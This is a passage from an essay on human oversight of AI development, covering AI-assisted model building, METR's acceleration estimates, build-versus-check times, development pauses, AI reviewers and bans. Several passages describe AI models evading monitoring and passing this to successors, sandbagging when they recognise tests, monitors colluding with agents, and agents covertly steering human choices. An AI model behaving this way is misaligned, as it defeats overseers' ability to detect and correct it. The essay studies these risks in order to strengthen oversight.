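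Finally, an institution may have nobody to give orders to. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once a developer has published a model's weights, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. Someone could download the model, remove its safeguards and run it on rented computers in a country without AI laws. Rosenbacke and colleagues also worry about military and intelligence systems, which they expect to be the most secretive and the most likely to do irreversible damage. They suggest that legislatures use their control of the budget to demand answers about who can stop such systems.

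### AI that builds AI

Oversight also fails when new systems arrive before people have understood the previous ones. This is becoming more likely because AI companies use their models to develop the next ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures, which Pistillo and colleagues bring together:

| Company | Measure | Figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
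| Anthropic | Work in which Claude at least "collaborates" | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | New code in the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Over 90% in November |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays for each human workday in its research organisation | 5.7 in November |

Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve what it does. It "collaborates" if it does large parts of the task under close direction. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area of this work that the company measured.

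These figures measure how much work agents do, but not how much it matters. An agent could spend its 5.7 workdays on experiments that nobody uses. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more informative, because an agent that leads a task makes many small decisions that people used to make.

METR tried to measure the effect on progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to interviews and to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

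METR also estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, but with a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without using AI, instead of twice as fast.

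In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual staff do. For example, researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which included fewer internal models, was 1.7 times.

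Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason not to publish them, but a regulator could read them in confidence.

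METR's investigation is an example of the problem. During its 11 weeks, Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, going by the dates in The Indian Express.

As agents get faster, companies also have more reason to cut human review. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, including ten days of review. If agents do the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and review takes up more than half of them. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people still do a share h of the original work and agents do the rest s times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

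1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

With h = 0.1 and s = 10, the project goes 5.3 times as fast. If the company also handed the review to agents, the project would take ten days. Keeping the human reviewers and making the agents infinitely fast would save the same amount of time. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect agents to be developing their own successors without human direction or approval in 2027 or 2028.

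### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing build and check times, which requires clear definitions of both. The time to build runs from the start of training until the system is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review that it defined beforehand. The review would establish what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They chose "time to check" over "time to understand" because a team can finish a review even if it never fully understands the model.

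Suppose a laboratory builds a new model every three months and its reviewers need four months to check each one. After two years, the laboratory has built eight models and the reviewers have checked six. If the laboratory then doubled its speed and the reviewers didn't, it would build 16 models in the next two years while the reviewers checked another six.

A second review team would reduce that backlog, but it wouldn't help if the laboratory ignored what the reviewers found. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for serious questions about one generation that remain open when the laboratory trains or releases the next. Astra's release left such a question open. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

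Review debt is more dangerous when the unexplained model helps build its successor. Suppose a model with a hidden tendency to evade monitoring helps select the next model's training data and writes some of the tests. The next model could inherit the tendency, pass tests that don't cover it, and be better at hiding it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". They present it as a risk that no one has yet observed, but a company that left its old findings unresolved would have trouble noticing it.

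To limit the debt, a laboratory would publish a rule in advance about what it must finish before the next major step. The rule might require it to complete certain tests, review serious incidents, and either resolve each important uncertainty or explicitly accept it. A laboratory in a hurry could get around the rule by accepting every uncertainty, so it would be safer to publish how many it accepted, who accepted them and how long each has been open.

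The time taken to build a model, the time taken to check it and the ratio between them do not prove that the model is safe. One laboratory might take 90 days to build a model and 30 to check it, and its reviewers might miss a backdoor. Another might take 30 days to build and 90 to check, and find and repair every serious fault. The first laboratory's model would be more dangerous, even though its ratio looks more reassuring. Equal times are not a special threshold either, because some models need much more checking than others.

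Companies could manipulate the numbers too. They could start timing the build late or define the review narrowly, and the count of open questions falls if reviewers stop asking them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to time both the build and the review and to keep the raw records. The numbers would be most useful for tracking one laboratory over time. If its build time fell from six months to three while the same review still took four, outsiders would have good reason to ask what the laboratory was leaving unchecked.

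### Slowing the system

If reviewers can't keep up, companies can give them more time. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

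Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend the wait.

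The best argument for waiting is that reviewers can use the time before a new model influences its successors. Two weeks is enough to run tests prepared in advance, but far too short for an investigation like METR's, which took 78 days and would just about fit into the longer period Amodei proposes. A fixed wait also matters more as development speeds up, because fourteen days is about 8% of a six-month cycle but nearly half of a one-month cycle.

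The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median results for two stages of AI development:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day hold, if it continues as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
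| 60-to-90-day hold from January 2027, covering every improvement in a model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can presumably start with better methods. Pausing one training run therefore seems to gain little time if the rest of the research carries on, but all these numbers come from a model of future AI progress and are very uncertain. The six weeks may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's stated purpose of improving its alignment work and protecting the model's weights from theft.

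A company could stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability instead of waiting a fixed time. Amodei wants the government to block training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed thresholds that the leading laboratories would share. Pistillo and colleagues quote his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Under a shared threshold, no company would lose customers by being the only one to stop, and work on harmless models could continue without delay.

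It is hard to decide when a model has crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. A model that recognises tests may perform worse on purpose, and experts disagree about what counts as adequate protection. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a cap would also slow harmless research, and a more efficient method could produce a dangerous model without exceeding the cap.

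Outsiders also can't verify a company's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to proceed.

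The 14-day hold has a similar weakness. It exempts safety, security and alignment work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A method that helps models remember instructions during long tasks, for example, would make them both safer and more capable. An independent supervisor with access to the computing records could check the dates fairly easily, but it would still have to judge whether work like this is exempt.

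A company that delays loses some of its lead over competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may be only weak evidence that investors weren't alarmed by the delay.

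Rodriguez thinks no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals could use the time to win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protection. Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

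Governments have the same problem with each other. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China responded by calling the idea a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would use up its lead if it alone slowed down for that long. He proposes widening the lead, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

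Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn that slowing AI could delay large benefits, such as new cures for diseases. But they think the US government should now prepare the means to slow development, in case the risks turn out to be serious. That seems sensible, because a government that waited for proof would have to write the rules and train inspectors while AI kept improving.

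### Speeding up the institution

Institutions can also try to work faster by using AI to review agents and by giving officials powers they can use at once. An AI reviewer can read every action and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's study of coding testers, an automated check blocked most dangerous commands, while the human testers let most through. Software can also check some work that no person could read in a lifetime, such as a long mathematical proof.

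A fast reviewer isn't much use if officials then need weeks to decide what to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written path for every concern, from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. They say bank supervisors settle most problems with letters and warnings, which work because a bank knows an order may follow.

An AI laboratory might let a reviewing system pause a suspicious job for an hour. A duty officer could extend the pause to a day, and an outside supervisor to a month. Only people could restart the job. The agent would then stop within seconds, and the slower institutions would have time to consider the evidence. This would take computing power, and the laboratory would lose work to false alarms. It would also need people on duty who understood the research well enough to overrule the software.

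The strongest objection to AI reviewers is that they may fail in the same way as the agents they review. Suppose a company plants 300 flaws and each of two AI monitors misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, about three flaws get past both. If both monitors come from the same model and miss the same flaws, all 30 get through, and the second monitor catches nothing the first missed. A monitor from another developer might miss different flaws, though developers use similar data and methods. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that monitors could collude with agents, and quote Anthropic's admission that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

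If AI does most of the reviewing, a person who sees only its summary may no longer be overseeing anything. Amodei says people should never surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, separates the question of whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of the analysis and decision-making that people do now. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, because an agent that prepares the options can effectively choose the result even when a person keeps the right to decide. In the trial where agents secretly favoured one option, people chose it 86% of the time.

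Overseers can use summaries, as ministers and company directors always have, but someone who sees only a summary can't detect a problem it leaves out. That person is approving the AI reviewer's judgement rather than overseeing the agent. To oversee the agent, they need to be able to open any original record, select records at random, and hear directly from staff and outsiders. They could also write down their own view of a proposal before reading the agent's recommendation.

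Random checks can show whether the summaries are generally reliable. If 5% of them left out something important, a person who compared 60 summaries with the original records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. But these checks would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage among millions of records. AI review is therefore good for finding common faults quickly, but it is a weak basis for trusting an agent with actions that nobody could undo.

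### Forbidding some uses

A ban doesn't require anyone to keep up with the agent. If the retailer's refund agent has no credentials to export customer data, it doesn't matter how fast the agent works or whether the duty manager is asleep. Bans are therefore best suited to preventing irreversible harm, where even a very fast reviewer may be too late.

AI companies could start by forbidding agents to make certain decisions about AI development. Pistillo and colleagues suggest including decisions to approve a costly training run, deploy a model inside the company or weaken the oversight of other agents. They also want companies to report every case where an agent makes one of these decisions anyway. The bans would be a small burden because people need to make these decisions only occasionally, but a tired executive could still approve whatever the agents recommended.

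Wider bans would stop certain kinds of AI development. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland now wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

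During a slowdown, people would go without the benefits of whatever AI companies would otherwise have built, including new medicines. They could still use existing models, which Rodriguez thinks could transform science, medicine and the economy on their own. She argues that most proposals for a slowdown concern only more powerful systems, although people often picture someone switching off ChatGPT.

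A ban on AI that builds AI would also be hard to define. Amodei points out that companies have for years used models for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter training data, and few people would want to forbid that. If a law allowed AI to do half of the research, companies would argue about how to measure that share. A clearer rule would ban training a model unless a responsible person can explain the main decisions, though inspectors would have to check that the person understood them.

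The strongest objection to a wide ban is that a competitor may ignore it. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that the United States has a large enough lead to manage that problem. He also asks whether Amodei would support a pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition depends on China.

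Rivals have agreed to inspections before. In 1987, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Inspectors could count missiles, but AI research is harder to check because the same computers can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. The temptation to cheat could also be greater, since AI companies expect that an early lead in automated research might become permanent. Before countries could rely on a ban, they would need a way to inspect how companies use their computers. Amodei thinks a global agreement of this kind is unlikely.
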